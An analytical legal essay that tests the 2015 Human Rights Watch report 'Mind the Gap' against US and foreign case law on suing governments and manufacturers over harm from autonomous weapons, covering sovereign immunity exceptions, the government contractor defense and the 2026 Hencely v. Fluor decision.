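# Civil liability for harm by autonomous weapons: the immunity argument of "Mind the Gap"

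## What the 2015 report claims about civil suits

Civil liability for harm by autonomous weapons concerns who, if anyone, must pay damages when a weapon that selects its own targets injures or kills someone unlawfully. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report published jointly by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues in detail that in practice nobody would have to. Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch who also taught at the clinic, wrote the report, and two clinic students, Avery Halfon and Dean Rosenberg, contributed significantly to the research, analysis and writing.

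The report came out in April 2015, ahead of a United Nations meeting in Geneva scheduled for 13 to 17 April. The meeting was held under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states had banned blinding lasers in 1995 (Human Rights Watch 2015). Docherty addressed the delegates on 16 April (Harvard Law School 2015). The report recommends that states adopt a binding treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and that they pass national laws to the same effect. Human Rights Watch was then coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 50 organizations seeking such a ban. Docherty was therefore writing in support of a ban and had little reason to look for the reading of the law most helpful to a plaintiff.

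No ban has followed, so victims still have only the existing law. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also published jointly with the clinic, repeats the complaint about accountability but asks for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the 128 states party to the convention agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, after some of them objected to the word "negotiate".

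### The weapon and the kinds of liability

Human Rights Watch defines fully autonomous weapons as systems that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Docherty starts with a common way of classifying robotic weapons, by the human's place in the decision "loop". Some weapons fire only on a human command, some fire on their own unless a human overrides them, and some fire with no human involvement. The definition covers weapons with no human involvement and those whose human supervision is only nominal. It would still cover a weapon if an officer had half a second to press an abort button, but not if the officer reviewed each target and could veto each strike.

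Part of the accountability problem therefore follows from the definition, which excludes cases where a particular person could have stopped the attack. Which weapons count as autonomous is still disputed. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

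Docherty wrote in 2015 that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, only precursors such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which respond automatically to incoming munitions. Such weapons now exist. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 while flying with no link to a human operator.

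Three bodies of law might apply to a death caused by an autonomous weapon. Under criminal law, a prosecutor must prove that a person committed a crime, and the person is then punished. Under civil law, the victim or the victim's family sues for an injury. The defendant can be a person, a company or a public authority, carelessness is often enough to establish liability, and the usual remedy is money. State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for its wrongful acts and make reparation.

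A state can pursue its citizens' claims against another state. In 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the USS *Stark*, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, with two missiles and killed 37 of the crew. Higginbotham (1992) recounts in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* that the United States took up the families' claims as its own, obtained more than $27 million from Iraq and distributed it to them. The families received this money without having to win a lawsuit.

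"Mind the Gap" accepts that state responsibility for a fully autonomous weapon could fall "relatively easily" on the state that used it. Its subject is personal accountability, meaning the legal responsibility of a particular person or company. There is an accountability gap, in this sense, when a weapon causes unlawful harm and the law can hold no person or company responsible, even if a state owes or pays reparation. The two categories overlap, since a victim who sues an army is bringing a civil claim that the state would have to pay. The report calls such suits a "shift toward state responsibility" but still counts their failure as part of the civil gap.

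### Why criminal law comes up short

Human Rights Watch explains that a crime requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. A machine can perform the act, such as an attack on civilians, but it has no intent, and international criminal courts generally try only human beings. The person who deployed the weapon would be directly responsible only if they meant to commit a crime with it. Although command responsibility seems a closer fit, Docherty finds problems with each element of this doctrine, which punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The machine cannot commit the underlying crime. The commander may have had no warning of what it would do, and may have been unable to stop it because it acted too fast or communications had broken down. Punishing the machine afterwards would be pointless. A court can try a human soldier who commits an atrocity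 without warning, but after an attack by an autonomous weapon it would have nobody to try unless an earlier incident had put the commander on notice. The Zaporizhzhia strike fits this pattern, since the operators chose what Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls "a target category, not a victim" when they programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a gas station.

### The civil argument

Civil law looks more promising at first, because a claim for negligence does not depend on anyone having intended the harm. A commander or programmer who should have foreseen the danger could be liable for it. Human Rights Watch nevertheless concludes that civil suits would be about as unlikely to succeed as prosecutions, on grounds that reduce to five premises:

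1. Suits cost too much and take too long, and they need experts and evidence that most victims lack.
2. The government that used the weapon is immune. Sovereign immunity bars suits to which a government has not consented, and the consent that the United States has given by statute has exceptions that would cover most uses of these weapons.
3. The manufacturer is shielded too, when it builds to the government's specifications or when the harm arises in combat. (The Supreme Court removed one of these protections in April 2026.)
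4. Even with no immunity in the way, a victim would find it hard to prove that the weapon was defective.
5. No-fault compensation, which pays victims on proof of harm alone, would give them money without holding anyone accountable.

Therefore civil law cannot fill the gap that criminal law leaves.

The first four premises are alternatives, so the argument doesn't need all of them to hold. A suit against the government fails if either the practical barriers or immunity defeats it. A suit against the manufacturer has to overcome the practical barriers, the contractor's protections and the problem of proof. Refuting one premise would therefore remove an obstacle without showing that any victim could win. But Docherty does need the obstacles to cover nearly all cases. "Mind the Gap" calls immunity an "almost insurmountable" hurdle and says civil liability in the United States would be "virtually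 impossible". Its one express exception is that anyone who designed or built a weapon with the specific intent to kill civilians would probably face liability, at least under criminal law.

The premise about no-fault compensation differs from the others because it depends on what accountability is for. Docherty wants it to provide deterrence, blame, and recognition that someone wronged the victim. By that standard, even a successful lawsuit falls short of a criminal conviction, because damages carry less condemnation and nobody goes to prison. The immunity of armies and contractors still matters to Docherty's argument because a civil judgment can stigmatize a defendant and deter others to some degree. The legal barriers would take away this partial accountability.

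### Cost, distance and secrecy

Human Rights Watch gives the practical barriers to suing a single paragraph. Lawsuits are long and expensive, and one about a fully autonomous weapon would need lawyers and engineers. Time, money and expertise are often enough to deter people from suing in their own country. They would be a greater obstacle for someone living far from the state that used the weapon or from the headquarters of the company that made it. Docherty accepts that a lawyer or a nongovernmental organization might take on some cases and find experts to examine the technology. But she expects the government to reply that the technology is a state secret, or to obstruct the analysis otherwise.

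The paragraph cites no case for the point about secrecy. A good example is a suit over the Phalanx, one of the precursors that Docherty names. The plaintiffs, who included relatives of 23 of the sailors who died on the *Stark*, sued General Dynamics and other contractors, alleging that the ship's Phalanx system was defective in manufacture and design and that the companies had concealed the defects. The Navy's inquiry had blamed the crew's conduct and readiness, including the commander's failure to recognize the threat. The federal government, which was not a defendant, intervened and asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because of the state secrets privilege. Elsea and Liu (2022), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, describe this as a judge-made doctrine that protects sensitive national security information from disclosure in civil litigation.

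The head of the government department concerned must claim the state secrets privilege after personally considering the matter. Higginbotham explains that the secret evidence is then normally excluded and the plaintiff continues with the remaining evidence. A court dismisses the suit if that evidence cannot support the claim. Some courts also dismiss when the privilege would deprive the defendant of a valid defense, or when the subject of the suit is itself a state secret.

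The families still had 2,500 pages of evidence over which the Navy claimed no privilege, including a statement from the ship's former captain, two from former General Dynamics employees, and eleven congressional reports. Higginbotham, writing for the federal appeals court in 1992, accepted that a judge or jury might find in this material "problems, or even wrongdoing" by the company, but still dismissed the case. To prove a defect, the families had to show what the Phalanx was supposed to do in the exact situation the *Stark* was in, and why it had not done it. Their documents described only the general limits of its performance, and the detailed data were secret. The court also held that the case would have to be dismissed even if the public evidence had been sufficient, because witnesses who knew the secrets might reveal some of them under cross-examination. Higginbotham called dismissal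 "a harsh sanction" but wrote that the plaintiffs had proposed no intermediate solution that could fully protect the secrets.

A year earlier, another federal appeals court had dismissed an almost identical claim over a sailor's death on the *Stark*, in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991). Judge Winter reasoned that the plaintiff could not even raise a factual dispute about fault without data on the system's design and testing and on the ship's rules of engagement. The *Bareford* families also lost, although they had offered a great deal of public evidence and the *Zuckerbraun* plaintiff had offered almost none.

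These cases suggest that, of the obstacles in Docherty's premise, cost and expertise matter less than secrecy. The *Bareford* families had able counsel and inside witnesses and still lost. Secrecy ended both suits as a matter of law, before any trial, which makes it a more serious obstacle than the label "practical" implies. A claim that a weapon's targeting software was defective would raise the same question of what the system should have done in the circumstances, and a government would have at least as much reason to keep the answer secret.

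The precedent has limits. The Phalanx was a defensive system that allegedly failed to stop a missile. The typical victim of a fully autonomous weapon would instead complain that it attacked the wrong person, and some of the evidence for that would be in the open at the site of the strike. The privilege also belongs to the government, so a manufacturer could not invoke it if its government chose to stay out of the case.

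Forensic analysis established that the Zaporizhzhia drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that such analysis can go much further. When a drone flies behind enemy lines and jamming has cut its communications, nobody can verify what it detected or what it was aiming at, even after the strike. In these cases, the evidence that Docherty worried a government would withhold may not exist.

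### Why the argument rests on American law

Nearly all of the civil analysis in "Mind the Gap" concerns the United States, for two reasons. The country has a reputation as the best place in the world to be a plaintiff, so victims who could not succeed there would be unlikely to succeed elsewhere. The United States and its companies were also among the leaders in the relevant technology, so any comprehensive system of civil accountability would have to work under American law.

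The inference from American courts to all others holds only if American courts are the most favorable for this kind of claim. Their reputation for favoring plaintiffs comes from injury law in general, while the likely plaintiff here is a foreigner suing over a military operation abroad. Judging by its title, one of the articles Docherty cites for this reputation is about the "often insurmountable" hurdles that foreign claimants face in American class actions. Such a plaintiff could do better in a country with smaller awards but narrower immunity for its armed forces.

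The second reason does not depend on that comparison, but events have limited where it applies. The autonomous drones that Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports have killed people so far were Ukrainian and Russian, so claims against the forces that launched them would first be against governments other than that of the United States.

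## Suing the government that used the weapon

The obvious defendant after an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon is the military that used it. In Human Rights Watch's example, a victim's relative argues that the military was negligent or reckless to use a weapon prone to violating international humanitarian law, or to use it where civilian casualties were likely. An American court would first have to decide whether the government had agreed to be sued.

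### The government's consent and its limits

The federal government consents to be sued for injuries mainly through the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946. Congress spent some 28 years drafting the Act, as the Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Spelar* (1949), to replace a cumbersome system in which injured people asked Congress for a private bill.

Most of the act is now in the United States Code's *Tort Claims Procedure* (2023). It makes the government liable for injuries "in the same manner and to the same extent as a private individual", but not for punitive damages. So even a plaintiff who won would not receive the kind of award that most clearly condemns a defendant, which matters to Docherty, who wants accountability to include blame.

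The consent covers only harm caused by the "negligent or wrongful act or omission" of a government employee. A weapon is not an employee, so the plaintiff would have to trace the death to a careless employee. When a soldier shoots the wrong person, the shot can be the wrongful act, but with an autonomous weapon that act has to come earlier, such as when an official approved the weapon or an officer chose where to launch it. Earlier decisions are more likely to involve policy, and the government has kept its immunity for policy decisions.

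A claim fails if it falls under any of the FTCA's exceptions. Docherty relies on the exceptions for discretionary functions, combatant activities and claims arising in foreign countries.

### Decisions of policy

The discretionary function exception, in section 2680(a), bars claims based on "a discretionary function or duty" of an agency or employee, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Courts apply it in two steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*. They ask first whether the employee had a choice, and then whether policy considerations could influence that choice. The Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that the exception does not cover an employee's failure to follow a specific, binding instruction, because the employee had no choice to make.

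Choosing a weapon clearly meets both conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* explains that in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court found that selecting a design for military equipment is a discretionary function. Decisions to buy an autonomous weapon, accept a certain error rate or use the weapon in a city would almost certainly count too. Docherty adds that American courts are reluctant to look closely at military decisions that affect foreign affairs.

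Some mistakes would fall outside the exception. For example, a technician might skip a test of the target-recognition software that a regulation required before every launch. The technician would have had no discretion over whether to run the test. The exception alone would therefore not make civil liability "virtually impossible".

### Combat, and the case of Iran Air Flight 655

Section 2680(j) keeps the government immune from claims "arising out of the combatant activities of the military or naval forces" in "time of war". Docherty illustrates this with *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a suit over a civilian airliner decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

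On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States had been protecting Kuwaiti tankers there during the war between Iran and Iraq, and the ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft, and its route passed near the ship. The crew of the *Vincennes*, which carried the computerized Aegis air-defense system, mistook the plane for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

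Heirs of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently. They also sued several companies involved in building Aegis, alleging that design defects had contributed to the mistake. A trial court dismissed both sets of claims. The Ninth Circuit agreed, but rejected the defendants' broadest argument, that courts may not review military operations at all. Judge Stephen Reinhardt noted that in 1900 the Supreme Court had ordered the return of two fishing boats that the Navy had seized in the Spanish-American War. He concluded that courts could hear claims by enemy civilians, especially when they asked only for money. The court still had to decide whether Congress had consented to this suit.

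Congress had never declared war on Iran, but Reinhardt read "time of war" to cover any "organized series of hostile encounters on a significant scale" with another nation's forces, if the executive branch had deliberately entered into them. He observed that the United States had fought in Korea, Vietnam, Panama and Kuwait without a declaration. The Fifth Circuit (1998) later took the same approach to the Persian Gulf conflict.

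Reinhardt did not discuss some evidence against this reading. During the Korean War, Congress passed resolutions to keep the combatant activities exception in force during the national emergency, but no later than August 1953. The resolutions would have been unnecessary if everyone had agreed that the exception covered undeclared fighting, though Congress may simply have been careful. Courts are unlikely to return to the narrower reading now, because it would expose the government to claims from nearly every conflict since 1945.

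Reinhardt gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted the exception. The prospect of liability makes people more careful, and Congress did not want troops to hold back in combat. Damages compensate innocent victims, but war produces so many that singling out those injured by American negligence would make little sense. Damages also punish, and few Americans would want to punish service members for harming people on the enemy side while defending their own lives.

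The arguments about caution and punishment apply poorly to autonomous weapons. The people who program and approve such a weapon work far from the fighting, where they can easily take more care, and it can fire when no one on its own side is in danger. A plaintiff could use this to argue for a narrower exception, but would probably lose, because Reinhardt held that the test is "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance". Under that test, it made no difference whether a missile was "smart" or dumb, or whether the people who chose the target did so wisely or foolishly. The opinion does assume that a person gives the order or fires the weapon for a military purpose, but an officer who launches an autonomous weapon against enemy forces would satisfy that assumption.

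Reinhardt also prevented plaintiffs from using the Public Vessels Act to avoid the FTCA's combat exception. That Act usually governs claims over the operation of government ships and has no express exception for combat. The court read one into it because the FTCA's express mention of naval forces would otherwise have had almost no effect.

The claims against the manufacturers failed on a different ground, because private companies have no sovereign immunity. The court held that federal law preempted these claims, meaning it displaced the law the families were suing under. In Reinhardt's view, the exception was meant to ensure that nobody owed a duty of reasonable care to the people American forces fired at. Holding the builders of Aegis liable would have created such a duty.

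The families eventually received money, but not from a court judgment. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result in *Koohi*, noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates but was careful not to acknowledge any wrongdoing. A larger payment followed in February 1996, when the two governments settled a case that Iran had brought in the International Court of Justice, which McCarthy (1991) analyzed in *U.S.S. Vincennes (CG 49) Shootdown of Iran Air Flight #655*. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others, again without admitting liability. The sailors of the *Stark* also lost in court and were compensated through an agreement between governments.

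### Harm in a foreign country

The foreign country exception, section 2680(k), excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country", whether or not there is a war and no matter how careless the government was.

*Spelar* shows that a place can count as a foreign country even when the United States controls it. Mark Spelar, a flight engineer for an American airline, died in a take-off crash in 1946 at Harmon Field, an air base in Newfoundland that the United States had leased from Britain for 99 years. His estate blamed the government's negligent operation of the base. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the lease had not transferred sovereignty, so the base was still in a foreign country. (Docherty places the base in Canada, which Newfoundland joined only in 1949.) In *Burna v. United States*, an appeals court applied the same reasoning to Okinawa while the United States was administering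 the island.

The victim's nationality is also irrelevant. A 1942 draft of the FTCA would have excluded claims arising abroad only if the claimant was a foreigner, but Congress dropped that condition at the Attorney General's suggestion. The government's liability depends on the law of the place where the wrongful act occurs, and Congress did not want foreign law to determine what the United States owed.

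For a time, some appeals courts let plaintiffs avoid the exception by showing that officials had planned the harmful act in the United States. This "headquarters doctrine" would have helped victims of autonomous weapons, since most of the human decisions behind an attack could have been made in an American office or laboratory. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Humberto Alvarez-Machain was a Mexican doctor whom the Drug Enforcement Administration suspected of helping to torture one of its agents. The agency had Mexican nationals abduct him and fly him to Texas, where federal officers arrested him. After a federal court in California acquitted him in 1992, he sued for false arrest, and the Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because agents in California had directed the abduction.

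Justice David Souter, writing for the Supreme Court, reasoned that a plaintiff could almost always point to some negligence inside the United States, so allowing suits on that basis would leave little of the exception. Lawyers in 1946 also generally understood a claim to "arise" where the injury happened. The Court therefore held that the exception bars every claim for an injury suffered abroad, wherever the wrongful act took place. If faulty code written in Virginia led a drone to kill a family in Yemen, the claim would arise in Yemen.

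### Why suing the soldier does not help

In 1988, Congress blocked plaintiffs from avoiding these rules by suing the officer who launched the weapon. If the Attorney General certifies that an employee was acting within the scope of the job, the United States replaces the employee as defendant, and the claim becomes subject to all the FTCA's exceptions.

As a result, nobody may be liable. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), an American sergeant's family sued an Army doctor over brain damage to a baby born at a military hospital in Italy. The family could not sue the government because the injury had occurred abroad. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the doctor therefore remained liable, since the 1988 law made a suit against the government the exclusive remedy and that remedy was unavailable. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that employees are immune even when an exception also protects the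 government.

The 1988 law allows suits against employees for violating the Constitution or a federal statute that authorizes such suits. Neither exception is likely to help a foreign civilian. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to allow a constitutional claim by the parents of a Mexican boy whom a US Border Patrol agent had shot across the border. The Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue for some violations of international law, does not waive the government's immunity, as Reinhardt noted in *Koohi*.

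### Where the exceptions overlap

Any one of the three exceptions is enough to bar a suit, so a plaintiff has to avoid all of them. The table shows how they would apply to different uses of an autonomous weapon.

| Situation | Discretionary function | Combatant activities | Foreign country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat abroad | Bars claims over policy choices | Applies | Applies |
| Isolated strike abroad, outside any war | Bars claims over policy choices | Probably does not apply | Applies |
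| Combat inside the United States | Bars claims over policy choices | Applies | Does not apply |
| Peacetime accident inside the United States | Bars claims over policy choices | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Docherty's case for immunity is stronger than it needs to be for combat abroad, the most likely use. Even if a court narrowed the meaning of "time of war" or took a stricter view of discretion, the foreign country exception would still defeat the claim. On the high seas, where that exception does not obviously apply, *Koohi* would be an obstacle for the plaintiff.

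But her conclusion that the military would likely be immune from "any claims relating to the development or use" of these weapons is too broad. If an autonomous drone on a peacetime test flight in Nevada attacked a passing car, the driver's family could not challenge the decision to develop the drone or to test it there. They could sue, though, if a technician had ignored a mandatory safety check. A soldier hurt in the same accident could not sue, because the *Feres* doctrine, a rule created by judges, bars service members from suing the government for injuries connected with their service.

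Another exception, which Docherty does not discuss, could matter if American forces deliberately used such a weapon against someone in the United States. Section 2680(h) bars claims for assault and battery unless the employee was an officer with power to search, seize evidence or make arrests. Most soldiers have no such power, so the family would have to frame its claim as negligence, and the government would reply that the claim was really for battery.

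A recent case about a raid on the wrong house resembles a domestic targeting error. FBI agents broke into a family's home, set off a grenade and held the occupants at gunpoint before realizing their mistake. According to the Institute for Justice's *Unanimous Supreme Court Victory! For Victims Of FBI Wrong-House Raid* (2025), written by the family's lawyers, the commander blamed a GPS device but threw it away before anyone could analyze it. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to continue in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025). But the Court also held that the special rule for law enforcement officers lifts only the bar on claims such as battery, according to SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States* (2025), so the lower courts still had to consider the discretionary function exception. A victim of a domestic targeting error can therefore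 sue, but the suit may still be dismissed.

Congress could change all of this by statute. In 2022 it let people harmed by contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base in North Carolina, sue the government, and it barred the government from relying on the discretionary function exception. Even that law excludes claims arising out of combatant activities.

### Courts outside the United States

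Docherty relies mainly on a 2013 ruling to extend her conclusion about American courts to those of other countries. In that ruling, the United Kingdom's Supreme Court let the families of British soldiers killed in Iraq sue their government, but said the Ministry of Defence would remain immune for "high-level policy decisions" and for decisions made in the heat of battle.

The ruling helps her less than this suggests. One group of claims concerned a tank crew hit by another British tank, and alleged that the ministry had failed to supply equipment and training that would have helped crews recognize friendly vehicles. The court let those claims proceed because officials had made the relevant decisions well away from the battlefield. A claim that an autonomous weapon had inadequate target recognition would be similar, although a government owes its own soldiers duties that it may not owe to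 foreign civilians.

Two of the sources in Docherty's footnotes are even weaker. She cites section 10 of Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 to show that the government is immune for everything its forces do on duty. That section concerned injuries to members of the armed forces, not to civilians, and Parliament suspended it in 1987. She also cites *Just v. British Columbia* (1989) as a finding that the Canadian government was immune for policy decisions. Canada's Supreme Court recognized immunity for true policy decisions in that case, which concerned a boulder that fell on a car, but it treated road inspection as a practical matter and ordered a new trial of the driver's claim.

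Her remaining authority, *Germany v. Italy* (2012), concerns a state's immunity from the courts of other states. Italian courts had allowed victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany, and the International Court of Justice held that this violated Germany's immunity. The judgment does not prevent claims against a state in its own courts. Italy's Constitutional Court resisted even the rule about foreign courts, refusing in 2014 to give the judgment effect within Italy.

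American law is similar to the international rule. Under the United States Code's *General exceptions to the jurisdictional immunity of a foreign state*, a victim can sue a foreign government for an injury that occurred in the United States, but not if the claim is based on a discretionary function. The families of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia could not use this provision to sue Russia, because the deaths occurred in Ukraine.

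Rulings by the courts of states that carried out attacks are a better test of Docherty's inference, and they are mixed. In Israel, a statute exempts the state from liability for acts of war, and in 2022 the Supreme Court upheld an amendment that also bars claims by residents of Gaza because the government has designated it hostile territory. In 2009, an airstrike ordered by a German colonel killed many civilians near Kunduz, Afghanistan. German courts rejected claims over the strike, and the Federal Court of Justice held in 2016 that the German law on officials' liability does not cover military operations abroad. The Constitutional Court turned down the families' complaint in 2020 but expressed doubt about such a complete exclusion.

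In November 2022, by contrast, the District Court of The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, and ordered it to compensate surviving relatives. The court found that the state had not shown that its forces had enough information to treat the compound as a military target. In the United States, either the foreign country exception or the combatant activities exception would have ended such a case before a court considered that question.

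The Chora ruling undermines the inference from American law, because foreign civilians won a claim over a combat decision that American courts would not have heard. It is one trial court's judgment, and the German and Israeli decisions suggest that most victims would still lose. But under its reasoning, a state would have to show what information justified an attack. That could be especially hard with an autonomous weapon, because no person had assessed the target and the only record of what the weapon detected might have been destroyed with it.

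## Suing the company that made the weapon

A company has no sovereign immunity, so a family that cannot sue the army might sue the manufacturer instead. Docherty, writing for Human Rights Watch, expects that suit to fail too. She argues that manufacturers are immune if they built the weapon to a design the government chose or if the harm arose from wartime activities. Judges created both protections by reasoning from exceptions in the FTCA, although the Act does not cover contractors. The first protection still stands, but the Supreme Court rejected the broad form of the second in April 2026.

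### Designs the government approved

The government contractor defense comes from the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In 1983, David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach during a training exercise but drowned because he could not get out. The escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. His father sued the manufacturer under Virginia law and won $725,000 from a jury, but an appeals court overturned the award.

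Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, agreed that federal law could preempt such a claim. Officials who choose a military design have to trade safety against combat effectiveness, and the discretionary function exception keeps courts from second-guessing them. A suit against the supplier would bring the second-guessing back, and the supplier would pass the cost on to the government in higher prices. Scalia therefore held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

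1. The government approved "reasonably precise specifications".
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that a government officer, not just the contractor, considered the disputed feature. The third removes a supplier's incentive to hide risks. The defense applies to suits by civilians as well as soldiers. Scalia's example was a person who sues the maker of a fighter plane over engine noise.

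Scalia gave two more examples to show the defense's limits. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open, so the defense does not protect the manufacturer. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can deliver that capacity and also include a safety feature that state law requires. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, feared that the defense would still protect companies whose plans had received only a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect.

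Docherty acknowledges most of these limits. She accepts that the defense would not cover weapons bought off the shelf or designs the military rubber-stamped, citing a 1989 appeals court decision on the second point in footnote 84. In the same footnote, she concedes that a manufacturer could be liable if its weapon departed from the specifications or if it deliberately concealed known risks. The word "deliberately" overstates the defense. Scalia required a warning, so a company that knew of a danger and neglected to mention it would also lose its protection.

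Her main inference is weaker. She argues that manufacturers of such complex weapons would be immune because militaries would "almost certainly play an important part" in designing them. But the military can be closely involved in a project without considering the feature that caused the harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fifth Circuit held in a 2010 decision on canal failures during Hurricane Katrina that precise specifications for one part of a project do not protect the contractor for the rest. The Eleventh Circuit had apparently taken a broader approach in 2003, looking at the Army's maintenance procedures as a whole. In 2026 the Supreme Court endorsed the narrower approach, explaining that *Boyle* generally does not preempt a claim when the specifications did not address the alleged defect.

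### The protection for wartime activities

The second protection began with *Koohi*, in which the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims against the builders of Aegis. A California trial court extended it in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993), a case that Docherty also cites. A missile fired from an American aircraft had hit a vehicle in Kuwait and killed six Marines, and their families blamed a manufacturing defect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that the aims of injury law are out of place in combat, whether the defendant is the government or a supplier.

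The *Bentzlin* court also held that *Boyle* protected the manufacturer because the government had closely supervised production. A New Jersey court disagreed in a 2013 case about a defective machine gun, reasoning that a production error is not a government decision. This is the better reading of *Boyle*, since a badly made missile does not conform to its specifications.

Docherty's report does not discuss the version of wartime protection that became most influential. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), former prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq alleged that interrogators and interpreters employed by two contractors had taken part in torturing them. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the state-law claims. It held that federal law preempts a claim arising from a contractor's part in combatant activities if the contractor was integrated into those activities and the military kept command.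 The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and the Carolinas, adopted this rule of battlefield preemption in 2014. At least one trial court had refused to extend the combatant activities exception to contractors at all, because it held that only Congress could do so. Docherty therefore overstated how settled the law was, even in 2015, by stating flatly that contractors "are immune" from wartime claims.

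### *Hencely v. Fluor*

The Supreme Court case *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) arose from a bombing at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked on the base, was walking toward the start of a five-kilometer race. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, stopped to question him, and Nayeb detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely. It fractured his skull and left him permanently disabled.

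Nayeb worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided logistics at Bagram. The Army required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and had cleared Nayeb although it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban. The Army's investigators still held Fluor primarily responsible for the attack. Fluor was supposed to keep workers like Nayeb in constant view outside their work sites. Its supervisors did not know who was responsible for him, and they let him check out tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. They also did not escort him off the base after his shift, and he went undetected for nearly an hour.

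Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law, and the Fourth Circuit held that battlefield preemption barred the suit. On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 6 to 3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no constitutional provision, statute or precedent justified preempting claims over conduct that the government had "neither ordered nor authorized". The Army had required Fluor to employ Afghans, but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas compared the contract to the one in Scalia's air conditioner example, because Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and state law.

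Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution bars such suits because it gives Congress and the president the power to wage war. Thomas answered with cases in which the Court had held officers liable for wartime acts, including an 1804 decision against a Navy captain who had seized a Danish ship.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, accepted the constitutional argument. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base. A jury would then have to judge a wartime decision, after lawyers had questioned commanders and demanded sensitive documents. This objection would be stronger in a suit over an autonomous weapon, because the manufacturer would almost certainly blame the officer who launched it.

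*Hencely* has changed the law well beyond the Fourth Circuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone ...* (2026) lists the tests used by the appeals courts in Washington and Philadelphia among those the decision displaced. According to the report, Congress could restore the protection by statute, as it has done for contractors that test atomic weapons.

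The decision leaves manufacturers several arguments. It concerned a contract for services and an injured American soldier, and *Boyle* still applies to equipment. Thomas assumed, as the Fourth Circuit had, that Fluor had acted against its instructions, and Hencely still has to prove his case. Neither Thomas nor Alito discussed *Koohi*, which is closer to a case about an autonomous weapon because foreign civilians were suing over a targeting system. The *Koohi* court dismissed their claims without asking whether the Navy had chosen the alleged defects, which is hard to reconcile with Thomas's reasoning. A court in the western states might nevertheless follow *Koohi* until a higher court overrules it.

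### Defenses, immunities and claims under international law

Another 2026 decision undermines Docherty's description of these protections as an extension of the government's own immunity. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, which FindLaw reproduces, immigration detainees sued the company that ran their detention center for allegedly forcing them to work. The company relied on *Yearsley* (1940), in which the Supreme Court held that a contractor that built river dikes as the government directed was not liable for the farmland they washed away. Justice Elena Kagan explained in February 2026 that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defense on the merits, not immunity from suit, because it applies only if the contractor stayed within a lawful authorization.

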